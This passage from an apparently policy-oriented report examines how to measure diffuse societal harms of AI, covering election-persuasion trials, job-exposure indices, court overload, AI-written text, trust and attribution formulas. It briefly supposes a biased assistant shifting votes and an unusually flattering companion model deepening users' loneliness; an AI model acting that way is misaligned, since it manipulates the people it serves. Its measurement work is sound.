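| 0.1 percentage points | 3.9 million |

Detecting a change ten times smaller requires a hundred times as many people. In a country with ten million voters, a trial would need 7.8 million of them to detect a change of 0.1 percentage points. Yet 0.1 percentage points is 10,000 votes, as many as the biased assistant moved in the earlier example of a European election.

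A trial can need fewer people if researchers have good background data. If people's past votes and opinions explained 80% of the variation in how they vote, the trial would need a fifth as many people, or about 785,000 in each group. It needs more people if researchers can only offer AI and few accept. If the offer raises use by 25 percentage points, its average effect is a quarter of the effect of using AI, and the trial needs 16 times as many people.

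Studying more people may not make a natural experiment more accurate. A strike or holiday that affects all Italians will distort a comparison between Italy and France whether the study covers a thousand people or a million. Even without such an event, Kreitmeir and Raschky's data on 36,000 programmers were consistent with Italy's ChatGPT ban having any effect from a drop of almost 1 percentage point to a rise of 2 in the share active on a given day.

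Finding no effect is evidence of safety only if the study could have detected an effect large enough to matter. A regulator could ask researchers to state that size in advance and then check whether the results rule it out. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, removed political adverts from the feeds of tens of thousands of users for six weeks before the 2020 election and found no detectable effects. A Cato Institute research brief converts this result into an upper limit of 30 net votes for every $1,000 of extra spending by a party. If that limit held at any scale, the result would still be consistent with a party gaining up to 300,000 votes by spending another $10 million.

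### Data that only the companies have

AI companies know which version of a model each person used, when, for how long and for what. They can also give different versions to randomly chosen users, as in the staged release suggested earlier. But they generally don't know how users vote, whether they lose their jobs or how lonely they feel. A good study of diffuse harm needs data on both use and outcomes, so it usually requires users' consent and cooperation between a company and outside researchers.

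Without that cooperation, researchers use the data they can collect themselves. The Stack Overflow and GitHub studies used public records. Zhao and colleagues had to write a browser extension to block AI assistants and detect cheating, and only 326 of the 442 people in their follow-up shared data on their ChatGPT use. Some academics get more access by working with a company, as in the study of 1.5 million Claude conversations, but the company then decides which questions they can study.

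Legal access to usage data is patchy. The EU's Code of Practice gives independent evaluators access to models, but not necessarily to records of how people use them. The Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request data from the largest platforms and search engines to study systemic risks, but it covers an AI assistant only if the assistant qualifies as one of these.

AI companies could reasonably start from the terms of the 2020 project. The lead academics had the final say over the analysis plan and the text, Meta could not block publication, and the academics took no payment from Meta. The team registered its plan before seeing the data. But Meta took part by choice, and an AI company could decline. Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* lists several other papers from the collaboration, including studies of how Facebook ranks posts and lets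 people share them.

Larger trials would also raise an ethical problem, because they could change the result of an election. The Facebook experiment's samples were far too small to do that. If a company gave 3.9 million voters a model that moved 0.1% of them towards one party, the trial would move 3,900 votes, over seven times Bush's margin in Florida in 2000. Researchers could avoid this by running the trial when no election is near and measuring opinions instead, but they would then have to estimate how many of those opinions would have become votes.

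## Task-level measures as early signs of economic disruption

Natural experiments measure a harm after it has begun. Unemployment claims also rise only after layoffs, so a government that wants to retrain call-centre workers before they lose their jobs needs an earlier indicator. Several research groups therefore measure what AI can do, or already does, in the tasks that make up a job.

To work as an early warning, a task-level measure has to change before the harm occurs. The change also has to reflect the economy, since a score can rise just because researchers switched to a different rating method. Finally, the measure has to indicate roughly how many people could be affected, so that a labour department knows whether to plan for ten thousand or ten million.

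### Scoring a paralegal's job

The most widely used measure is occupational exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or is already used for. Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023), in *GPTs are GPTs*, took over 19,000 tasks from O*NET, the US government's database of occupations. They had people and GPT-4 label each task by whether a language model could at least halve the time it takes without lowering the quality:

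- **E0:** the model could not.
- **E1:** the model could do so through an ordinary chatbot.
- **E2:** the model could do so only with extra software built around it.

The paper's main score counts E1 tasks in full and E2 tasks as half. Tasks labeled core in O*NET get twice the weight of supplemental ones. The table applies this scoring to a paralegal, using a short list of tasks and labels invented for illustration.

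| Task | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Draft standard contracts | 2 | E1 |
| Search the firm's own files for evidence | 2 | E2 |
| Track deadlines in the firm's case system | 2 | E2 |
| Interview witnesses in person | 2 | E0 |
| Write routine letters | 1 | E1 |
| Deliver documents to the court | 1 | E0 |

The weights add up to 10, of which E1 tasks have 3 and E2 tasks have 4. The score is

(3 + 0.5 × 4) ÷ 10 = 0.5.

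The score would be 0.3 if E2 tasks had zero weight and 0.7 if they had full weight. The actual score for paralegals, based on GPT-4's labels, was 0.53.

Eloundou and colleagues estimated that about 19% of American workers were in occupations with at least half of their tasks exposed. They deliberately didn't distinguish between tasks where AI would help a worker and tasks where it would replace one, so an exposure score of 0.5 for paralegals doesn't mean that half of them will lose their jobs, or even that AI could do half their work. The human raters knew language models well but mostly didn't work in the occupations they rated, and they agreed with GPT-4 on only about two-thirds of the labels.

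### Five million workers or 74 million?

The half credit for E2 tasks largely determines how many people count as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) built a new index by giving seven open models recent news and research about each task, then adjusting the results to fit actual use of Claude. They counted the American workers in occupations that scored above 0.5 under different values of the credit.

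| Credit for tasks that need extra software | 2023 scores | 2026 index |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.5 million | 8.6 million |
| Half | 36.2 million | 30.1 million |
| Full | 74.1 million | 45.0 million |

Data cannot settle which row is right, because the choice is about how much to count software that nobody has built yet. Even with the credit for such software fixed at half, the scores of individual occupations changed greatly between the two indices. Paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while court reporters fell from 0.96 to 0.21. A retraining programme that relied on the older scores would have given court reporters high priority.

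The indices agree much better on which jobs are physical than on how exposed non-physical work is. *What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) finds a correlation of about 0.91 between its own scores and those of Eloundou and colleagues, which falls to about 0.4 when physical tasks are excluded. It reports this drop for three different rating models. The high overall agreement therefore comes largely from rating physical jobs, such as bricklaying, as less exposed than desk jobs, such as bookkeeping. Mouchel and colleagues found something similar when they looked only at tasks that the 2023 scores rate as exposed. Given one task that people used Claude for and one that they didn't, the 2023 scores ranked the used task higher about 54% of the time, compared with 64–67% for the newer indices.

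Changes over time are also hard to interpret. *AI Exposure Scores* (Lund, Euyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Yin and colleagues that repeated the 2023 method with three newer models and found a 3.6-fold divergence in average exposure. If a government saw exposure double, it couldn't tell whether AI had improved or the rater had started giving higher scores. Mouchel and colleagues' index partly addresses this by keeping dated releases that anyone can compare task by task. Averaging several indices may also help. Lund and colleagues report that five scores together explained 29.8% of the variation in unemployment risk between occupations, while no single score predicted it well.

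### Tests on real work

A tester can give a model actual work tasks instead of asking raters what it could do. For OpenAI's test GDPval, professionals with an average of 14 years' experience supplied tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) found in *GDPval* that the best models were approaching the professionals in the quality of their work, matching or beating them nearly half the time, and were improving at a roughly steady rate.

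The same month, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on remote work from real professional settings and found that they completed only 2.5% of it acceptably. Both results describe models from October 2025, which developers have since replaced, so neither shows what AI can do now. But the gap between them matters for anyone estimating the size of the disruption, because AI in the same month could do almost none of the work or nearly half, depending on which work the testers sampled and what they counted as success.

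The research organisation METR measures task length instead. It estimates the longest tasks a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled person. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, though a later correction lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. This measure changes early and fast, but METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, and the strongest models had reached that level by May 2026. A model that could manage two days of work and one that could manage two months might now get similar results.

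Task length also doesn't translate into a number of jobs. An employer can't hand over a day's work to a system that fails half the time unless someone can easily spot the failures. Anthropic has started to estimate task lengths from real use of Claude. This could help with the ceiling because real users don't run out of tasks.

### What people use Claude for

Usage data come later than capability tests but are closer to the harm, since a model that nobody uses at work can't displace anyone. The Anthropic Economic Index matches anonymised conversations with Claude to O*NET tasks. It also classifies them as automation, where Claude does the task for the user, or augmentation, where Claude helps the user learn or improve a piece of work. In the January 2026 edition, Anthropic reported over 3,000 different tasks, but the ten most common, mostly coding, made up 24% of conversations. Augmentation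 was slightly more common in the chat app, while automation dominated among businesses that connect their own software to Claude.

Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) added hourly data and a survey of users. About half of the roughly 9,700 respondents said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks, according to Enterprise DNA (2026). Respondents had chosen to use Claude, so the figure probably overstates the share among workers in general.

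An index built from one company's product can also rise because the company won customers from a rival. Tasks with no recorded use are even harder to interpret. Mouchel and colleagues found recorded Claude use for only 7.6% of the tasks they matched, but lawyers, for example, may do some of the other tasks with a specialised legal product that Anthropic can't see. Their measure also depends on the older scores, because Anthropic counts a task only if Eloundou and colleagues' labels say AI could help with it. If those labels wrongly marked a task E0, the measure would leave out any real use of AI for it. *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors* (2026) argues that usage therefore can't replace measures of capability.

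### The 19% gap

All four measures suggest that AI can now do a good deal of office work. The strongest sign so far that this affects employment comes from American payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed 3.5 to 5 million employees a month until June 2026 and ranked their occupations by Eloundou and colleagues' scores.

They found no widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4% after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, compared with 6% overall. But workers aged 22 to 25 did much worse in exposed jobs. For every 100 of them employed in the two most exposed fifths in November 2022, there were about 89 in June 2026. In the other three fifths, 100 had become 110. If the exposed group had kept pace, it would also have reached 110, so the shortfall is

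(110 − 89) ÷ 110 = 19%.

The 19% figure is a gap between two groups, and about half of it comes from growth in the less exposed one. It doesn't mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. The gap has widened from 15% in July 2025.

This gap arose mostly because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more, so layoff notices and unemployment claims would miss much of it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people use Claude to automate tasks. A one-standard-deviation increase in automation was associated with employment growth about 10 percentage points lower among the youngest workers. Augmentation showed no such association, and for workers over 40 it was associated with slightly faster growth. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if AI is the cause.

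The result is fragile, though. In the sample of firms with records going back to 2018, young workers' employment growth was 17.9 points lower in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed. Comparing occupations with similar shares of college graduates halves this gap to 9.1 points, with a 95% range from about −19.5 to +1.3, which includes both zero and the original gap. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that AI's effect may operate through education, because language models are good at the kind of knowledge that people learn from books. If so, adjusting for education would hide part of the real effect. They also found a smaller gap in national surveys, and they call all these results descriptive, not causal.

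### Was it remote work?

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) offers a different explanation. The jobs that people can do from home are mostly the ones that AI can help with, and the two rankings of occupations have a correlation of 0.77. Beginners are harder to supervise and teach when they work from home, so firms that went remote may prefer experienced staff.

One study used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job adverts from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, AI exposure and remote-work exposure each predicted a fall of around 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025, for a two-standard-deviation increase in exposure. When the study analysed both together, the remote-work effect remained, but the AI effect shrank so much that it was often indistinguishable from zero. Firms and regions that had actually advertised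 remote work in 2021 and 2022 also later hired relatively fewer juniors.

Young workers' difficulty finding jobs may have causes other than AI. Junior hiring began to fall in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released (Forked Lightning, *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*). A study by the economist Joshua Mask, described by Temple University (2026), found that new workers earned less in occupations suited to remote work, but found no consistent negative effect of AI exposure. Recent graduates had an unemployment rate of 5.7% in June 2026, compared with 4.1% for all workers (OPB, *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder*, 2026), but youth unemployment started rising before AI spread widely, according to the New York Fed's blog, Liberty Street Economics. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* (2026) attributes much of the problem to low hiring across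 the economy, which most hurts people looking for a first job.

When Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the remote-work explanation with Lambert and Schindler's measure, the difference for young workers fell only from 17.9 to 15.2 points. The two teams may disagree because Brynjolfsson and colleagues count employed people aged 22 to 25 in American payrolls up to mid-2026, while Lambert and Schindler measure the junior share of new hires in four countries up to 2025. Occupations' exposures to AI and to remote work are also so similar that any attempt to separate their effects depends heavily on the few occupations where the two differ.

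Both explanations could be partly right. Forked Lightning argues that remote work broke junior jobs into separate, well-documented tasks, which made those tasks easier to give to AI. Lambert and Schindler don't rule out large effects of AI on the labour market. Their evidence is a good reason not to attribute the whole 19% to AI, but it doesn't show that AI had no effect.

### From a task to a job

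Even a perfect measure of what AI can do would not show how many jobs will go. Suppose a law firm has 100 paralegals who spend half their time on exposed tasks, and AI halves the time those tasks take. That frees a quarter of their hours, or the work of 25 people. Several things then affect how many jobs the firm cuts:

- **Reliability.** If checking the AI's drafts takes up a fifth of the time saved, the saving falls to 20 people's work.
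- **Cost.** The firm gains only if the software and the staff who maintain it cost less than those 20 people.
- **Reorganisation.** The saving arrives as one free day a week for each of the 100 paralegals. To cut 20 jobs, the firm has to redistribute everyone's remaining work, including tasks that AI can't do.
- **Demand.** If cheaper legal work brings in 25% more of it, the firm needs 80 × 1.25 = 100 paralegals again. With 10% more work, it needs 88.
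- **New tasks.** If the firm also needs four people to answer clients' questions about how it uses AI, the 88 becomes 92.

With the same exposure, then, the firm might cut 20 jobs or none. It might even hire, if demand grows enough.

Task-level measures can overstate how much AI has changed output. In software development, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching increase in downloads, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). People still have to review and test the extra code, then find users for the product. An indicator based on coding activity would have shown a change up to six times as large as one based on releases.

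Adoption adds further delay. Employ America's *Don't Blame AI for the Rise in Recent Graduate Unemployment* cites a Census Bureau survey in which 3.7% of firms said they used AI in September 2023. More recently, the share answering yes to the same Census question rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis' *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). At that pace, half of firms would use AI in about five years. But the share of firms understates how many workers are affected, because large firms employ far more people than small ones. Surveys of workers find higher rates of use.

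### Years ahead, or measuring something else?

On one reading of this record, task measures give several years' warning of economic disruption. Eloundou and colleagues note that technologies such as the steam engine took decades to have their full effect, because businesses had to change how they worked. Firms are still adopting AI, and they can stop hiring beginners more easily than they can dismiss experienced staff, so any effect should appear first among beginners. For this reason, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks particular groups of workers as a leading indicator for the wider economy.

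The other reading is that exposure scores mostly identify desk jobs, which have had a bad few years for reasons that include remote work. Earlier forecasts of this kind did poorly. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts* cites a well-known estimate that about a quarter of American jobs were vulnerable to offshoring, yet a decade later most of those jobs were still growing healthily. TechInformed reports that Anthropic's own analysis, which combined exposure scores with Claude usage, found no systematic rise in unemployment in the most exposed occupations and only tentative signs of slower hiring of workers aged 22 to 25.

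At present the second reading better explains the start of the decline, since AI can't have caused a fall in hiring that began before firms were using it. The first reading better explains what has happened since, especially why the decline is concentrated in jobs where people use AI to automate tasks. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that exposed occupations had returned to roughly their pre-pandemic relative position by November 2022, so the later fall isn't just the end of a temporary boom.

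The timing of changes in hiring could help show whether task-level measures give early warning of economic disruption or only identify desk jobs. Suppose researchers take 40 desk occupations that are equally suited to remote work and need similar education. Tests show that AI becomes able to do the main tasks in 20 of them in 2027, but still can't in the other 20 by 2030. If the measures give early warning, hiring of young workers should fall in the first 20 and hold up in the rest. If they only identify desk jobs, hiring should change by about the same amount in both groups.

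To make this a fair test, researchers would have to publish the scores before the outcomes are known and keep the rating method fixed. They would also have to set a maximum delay, such as three years, or supporters of the first reading could always respond to a disappointing result by saying that the job losses are still to come. They would also need more precise estimates than today's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues' comparison of occupations with similar education has a 95% range more than 20 points wide, so a real fall of 9 points in young people's employment could be indistinguishable from no change.

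## Measuring the erosion of institutions

Payroll records tell economists how many people have jobs, but nobody keeps a comparable count of how well courts or newspapers work. Institutions here are the bodies and rules that people rely on to settle disputes, establish facts or make joint decisions, including courts, legislatures, the press, science and elections. AI could erode one in three ways:

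- **Overload.** More work arrives than the institution can handle properly, as when a court gets twice as many lawsuits but no more judges.
- **Disbelief.** People stop accepting what the institution establishes, as when voters dismiss a genuine recording as fake.
- **Abandonment.** People stop needing the institution or taking part in it, as when readers get their news from a chatbot and cancel the newspaper.

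### How much text is AI-written?

Much of the research related to overload estimates how much text AI helped to write. Software that judges one document at a time makes mistakes, so researchers often estimate a share across thousands of documents without deciding which ones AI wrote. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (2024) did this for peer reviews by comparing word frequencies in human and AI text. Suppose 2% of human sentences and 10% of AI sentences contain a certain word. If 4% of this year's sentences contain it, the AI share is

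(4 − 2) ÷ (10 − 2) = 25%.

The real calculation combines many words. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to complaints, press releases and job adverts, and also tested it on mixtures with a known AI share. For complaints, the calculation gave 1.8% when the true share was zero and 12.2% when the true share was 10%.

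The method's weakness is that it relies on a sample of AI text, which varies with the model and prompts researchers choose. Two studies of the same computer science abstracts from early 2024 estimated AI use at 35% and 18% (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026, *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*).

Holzwarth and colleagues estimate how much biomedical writing is AI-assisted without using a sample of AI text. In December 2025, 50% of biomedical abstracts contained the word "these", whereas the trend from before ChatGPT predicted 33%. Even if every AI-assisted abstract contained the word, AI must have helped with at least (50 − 33) ÷ (100 − 33) = 25% of all abstracts. Holzwarth and colleagues then count abstracts that contain at least one of a large group of such words. Nearly every AI-assisted abstract does, so the minimum should be close to the true share,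 which they put at 68% for abstracts and 89% for full papers. The method assumes that people's own vocabulary would have followed the old trend, so the estimates would be too high if people had started to imitate chatbots.

The table adds figures from *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026), *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), which covers Japanese research grants, and *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026).

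| Documents | Date | Estimate | Share of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer finance complaints | August 2024 | 17.7% | Text |
| Company press releases on Newswire | September 2024 | 23.8% | Text |
| United Nations press releases | Third quarter of 2024 | 13.7% | Text |
| Biomedical papers | December 2025 | 89% | Papers with any sign of AI help |
| Korean journal abstracts | 2026 | 72.1% | Abstracts with any sign of AI help |
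| Japanese grant abstracts | Fiscal year 2026 | 19.2% | Abstracts that a detector flagged |
| Web pages | August 2026 | About 24% | Pages with AI-generated text |

The last column explains part of the spread. A paper counts towards the 89% even if AI edited only one paragraph.

None of these figures measures overload. A complaints office that gets the same number of complaints in clearer English has less work. In countries where most people aren't native English speakers, 72% of biomedical papers showed signs of AI help in 2025, compared with 37% in English-speaking countries, which suggests that many authors wanted help with the language. The United Nations writes its own press releases, so their AI share doesn't measure how much work it receives.

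### Lawsuits without lawyers

A better proxy for overload is the amount of incoming work relative to the capacity to handle it. The science fiction magazine Clarkesworld temporarily stopped taking submissions in February 2023, when it was getting five times the usual number. Shah and Levy (2026) point out in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* that American federal courts generally can't stop taking cases, and that only Congress can give them more permanent judges.

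They report that, excluding prisoners, self-represented cases, in which someone goes to court without a lawyer, made up 16.8% of federal civil cases in fiscal year 2025, compared with a long-run average of 11%. In a random sample of complaints, the share that a detector flagged for AI text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) counts an average of 6,423 lawsuits a quarter by self-represented plaintiffs after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,152 before it.

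However, the total number of lawsuits rose by only 2.9%, because lawyers filed slightly fewer. Whether the courts are overloaded therefore depends on how much work each case creates. Shah and Levy counted docket entries, which are the motions, responses and orders in a case's file. By mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries per court in their first 180 days than before ChatGPT. Docket entries track a judge's workload more closely than the number of lawsuits does, although a one-line notice and a 50-page motion each count as one entry.

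It is unclear how much of the rise AI caused. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that the rise began in 2021, when household debt was also growing, and that the largest yearly jump came in 2025, as federal agencies cut back on enforcing consumer and civil rights law. Cohen-Sasson's data partly support the point about timing, since self-represented plaintiffs already brought 13.1% of cases in the last four quarters before ChatGPT, compared with 11.3% over the whole earlier period. But the share rose far faster after ChatGPT's release, by about 3 percentage points a year.

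The extra 2,271 lawsuits a quarter are about 35% of the later total. Cohen-Sasson estimates that 13.9% of freely written complaints in two large categories of cases show signs of AI drafting. If the same share held for all self-represented lawsuits, and nobody would have filed those complaints without AI, AI would explain roughly 40% of the rise. The true figure could be lower, because some of these people would have sued anyway, or higher, because the measure misses anyone who asked a chatbot how to sue and then wrote the complaint alone.

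The same rise may be a gain for plaintiffs, since more people are getting into court, but they don't seem to win more often. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the AI-flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, though people with weak cases may be more likely to use AI.

Courts also have to deal with citations invented by AI. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a database of decisions in cases where someone relied on AI-fabricated content. It held about 712 decisions in December 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, 2025) and 2,184 by 10 October 2026 (Vaquill, 2026). A case enters the database only if a court notices the problem and writes about it, so the tripling reflects some mix of more fabricated content and more checking.

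### Four reviews per paper

Overload in peer review can be hard to see. AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before, according to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026). ICLR, another large AI conference, received 19,525 submissions and 76,139 reviews, or almost four reviews per paper. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026), which reports the ICLR counts, warns that they don't show that automation caused the growth in submissions.

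Four reviews per paper can look healthy even when AI wrote many of them. Pangram Labs, an AI-detection company, estimated that AI had written about 21% of ICLR's reviews in full. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) cites this figure but notes that it isn't peer-reviewed. If the estimate is right, about 16,000 reviews may have involved little human reading. A conference could test its reviews by planting known errors in a few papers, with the authors' consent, and counting how many the reviewers catch.

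### Calling a true report fake

A politician who knows voters worry about fakes can dismiss a true report as fake. Researchers call the benefit of doing so the liar's dividend. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested whether it exists by showing people reports of political scandals with different responses from the politician.

Schiff and colleagues found that politicians who falsely called a report misinformation won more support, across party lines, than those who apologised or stayed silent. The tactic worked against written reports but mostly failed against video, and in another experiment a fact-check removed the gain. The false claims didn't measurably reduce people's general trust in the media, at least after a single exposure.

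The main experiments were finished by 2023, and fake video has become much more convincing since then. Repeating the experiments every year with the same clips would show whether real video is becoming less persuasive as evidence. According to the Brennan Center, Tesla's lawyers have already argued in court that Elon Musk's past remarks about the safety of self-driving cars could be deepfakes.

Trust surveys are the more obvious proxy for disbelief, but trust was falling long before generative AI tools existed. Gallup regularly asks Americans how much they trust newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly. The share with at least a fair amount of trust fell from 72% in 1976 to 45% in 2018 and 34% in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT's release. By September 2025 it was 28%.

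AI's apparent effect on trust in the media depends on which earlier trend one extends. Extending the average decline since 1976 gives a trust level of about 31% for 2025, which is 3 points above the measured level and would suggest that AI reduced trust. Extending the steeper decline since 2018 gives about 26%, which is 2 points below the measured level and would suggest that AI increased trust. Each survey has a margin of error of around 3 or 4 points, so neither difference is strong evidence of an effect.

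A fall in trust may also be deserved. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) reports that AI use in the opinion pages of three leading newspapers rose 25-fold in three years, almost always without disclosure. The rise began near zero, and a detector flagged under 1% of the articles over the whole period, but readers who learned of the undisclosed use might reasonably trust those pages less.

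### Readers who no longer visit

The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, said in October 2025 that human page views had fallen by roughly 8% in a year, and attributed this to AI and social media (statement reproduced in FlowingData, 2025). The figure depends heavily on telling people from bots. The Foundation saw the decline only after suspicious traffic, mostly from Brazil, had led it to update its bot detection.

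*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) isolates the effect of AI search summaries on visits to Wikipedia. Google began showing these summaries above its search results by default in the United States in May 2024, but not in the European Union until 2025. The paper compares search visits to about half a million English Wikipedia articles with visits to the same articles in German and, separately, in French. Visits to the English articles fell by 5.45% relative to the German ones and 4.82% relative to the French ones, or roughly 100 million visits a month.

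Only about 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so the effect on American readers was probably larger. The estimate could be wrong mainly if something else affected English readers in particular after May 2024. The result doesn't carry over to every site. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a study in which Google's summaries increased commenting on Reddit, which they often link to.

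A fall in visits to Wikipedia isn't in itself a harm if readers still get correct answers. The Wikimedia Foundation worries that it will lead to fewer volunteers and donors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Says AI Is Causing a Dangerous Decline in Human Visitors*, so the number of active editors would be a better proxy for abandonment. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite another study that found larger falls in readership for articles resembling ChatGPT's output, but weaker evidence of a fall in editing. On Stack Overflow, by contrast, the fall in questions was itself a loss of contributions.

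### Do institutions erode by design?

These proxies treat erosion as a possible side effect of AI, but *How AI Destroys Institutions* (Hartzog and Silbey, 2025) argues that it follows from how AI systems work. In the paper's account, institutions adapt without losing legitimacy because people in defined roles cooperate, explain their decisions and answer for them, and AI undermines this by weakening expertise, cutting deliberation short and isolating people from each other. For example, if benefits officers copy a system's recommendations, claimants get decisions without reasons they can challenge, and new officers never learn to judge claims. This can happen without anyone misusing the system. The theory of gradual disempowerment reaches a similar conclusion on the grounds that institutions will need people's work less.

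The Berkman Klein Center's *How AI Destroys Institutions* (2025) quotes the conclusion that, without rules to limit AI's spread, "the only remaining roads lead to institutional dissolution".

One counterargument is that institutions adapt, and that AI may increase what they can do. Peer review offers some evidence. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) reports that the AAAI conference gave each paper an AI review in addition to at least two human ones. Participants rated the AI reviews well on technical points but saw them as a complement to human judgement, according to the same paper. Another conference, ICML, used watermarked papers to catch reviewers who had broken a promise not to use AI, and rejected 497 papers as a result.

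This is evidence against the claim that dissolution is inevitable, since both conferences kept human reviewers and enforced their rules. It is weaker evidence against the rest of the argument, because AAAI didn't replace anyone's judgement. Conferences can also change their rules every year, whereas courts have to wait for legislation or new appointments. Researchers could test the "by design" claim by comparing similar benefits offices that use the same system differently. If offices that require officers to write their own reasons make fewer errors and lose fewer appeals, how people use the system matters at least as much as its design.

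### Which numbers could someone act on?

A proxy that shows a change in an institution can support a decision only if the remedy makes sense whatever caused the change, or if a comparison group shows that AI caused it.

| Proxy | What it could support | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI share of text | Description only | Time needed to handle each document |
| Docket entries per judge | More court staff | Difficulty of each entry |
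| Decisions on invented citations | Automatic citation checks | Fakes that nobody noticed |
| Reviews per paper | Description only | Errors that reviewers catch |
| Yearly experiment on false denials | Authentication of recordings | Effects of repeated exposure |
| Trust surveys | Description only | A similar population without AI |
| Search visits lost to AI summaries | Rules on how summaries link to or pay their sources | Effect on editors and donors |

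Docket entries are the easiest proxy to act on, because a court with twice the paperwork needs more staff whether the cause is ChatGPT or household debt. But when officials act on a proxy, they give people a reason to improve the number without improving the institution. A court that has to cut its backlog could dismiss self-represented cases more quickly, and a conference that promises four reviews per paper could let AI write them. The court would also need to track quality, for example by measuring how often appeal judges reverse its early dismissals.

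## Attributing a societal harm to one model

Officials can sometimes act on a harm without knowing its cause, but a regulator that wants to fine a developer or block a release needs to know whether AI contributed to the harm, how much of it AI caused, and which model was responsible. Detecting an effect of AI answers only the first question, though people often merge the three.

Suppose a natural experiment shows that AI companions make some people lonelier. Researchers would also need to know how many people use companions to estimate how much of a country's loneliness is due to them. Even then, they wouldn't know which company's product was responsible. When questions on Stack Overflow fell after ChatGPT's release, hardly any other chatbot could have caused the drop. There are now many chatbots, and studies of jobs and courts mostly measure the effect of AI in general.

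### From a relative risk to a share of cases

Epidemiologists estimate how much of a disease is due to one cause with the attributable fraction, the share of cases that would not have occurred without that cause. Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Bias assessment and correction for Levin’s population attributable fraction*, trace the most common formula to Morton Levin's work on smoking and lung cancer:

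attributable fraction = p(RR − 1) / (1 + p(RR − 1)).

Here p is the share of the population exposed to the cause, and RR is the relative risk, which is the risk for exposed people divided by the risk for everyone else. If 20% of adults use AI companions, and this makes them 1.3 times as likely as other adults to be lonely, the fraction is

0.2 × 0.3 / (1 + 0.2 × 0.3) = 0.06 / 1.06 = 5.7%.

Counting people gives the same answer. Out of 1,000 adults, 200 use AI companions and 800 don't. If 10% of the non-users and 13% of the users are lonely, there are 80 lonely non-users and 26 lonely users, or 106 lonely people in total. Without AI, 100 people would have been lonely, so AI accounts for 6 of the 106 cases. A model with 30% of the users accounts for 1.8 of those 6 cases, or 1.7% of all 106.

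The most important assumption behind these figures is that using a companion causes the extra loneliness among users. Lonely people may instead be more likely to use a companion. If users are 1.3 times as likely to be lonely but the companion itself raises their risk by only 10%, then AI accounts for about 2.4 of the 26 lonely users, and the fraction falls from 5.7% to 2.2%.

Levin's formula is still slightly off with the corrected relative risk of 1.1. It gives 2.0%, because it doesn't account for users having been lonelier to begin with. Ferguson and colleagues instead recommend a formula by Olli Miettinen, which multiplies (RR − 1) / RR by the share of cases that were exposed. In this example, that is 0.1/1.1 × 26/106, or 2.2%. Miettinen's formula also suits AI because researchers could survey lonely people about which companions they use, without needing any company's user numbers.

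The 1.7% also depends on every model having the same effect per user. Suppose the model with 30% of the users is unusually flattering and raises their risk by 70%, while the other models raise their users' risk by about 13%. The average increase is still 30%, but this model accounts for 4.2 of the 6 extra cases, or 4.0% of all loneliness.

Finally, the shares of harm attributed to different causes may not add up to their combined share. *Attributing the burden of cancer at work* gives an example with two exposures that nobody has at the same time. One affects 20% of people and doubles their risk, and the other affects 30% and triples it. Levin's formula gives 16.7% and 37.5%, a total of 54%, but the two together cause only 44% of cases. This happens because each calculation leaves the other exposure's extra cases out of the total. Dividing each exposure's extra cases by the full total gives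 11% and 33%, which add up to the correct 44%.

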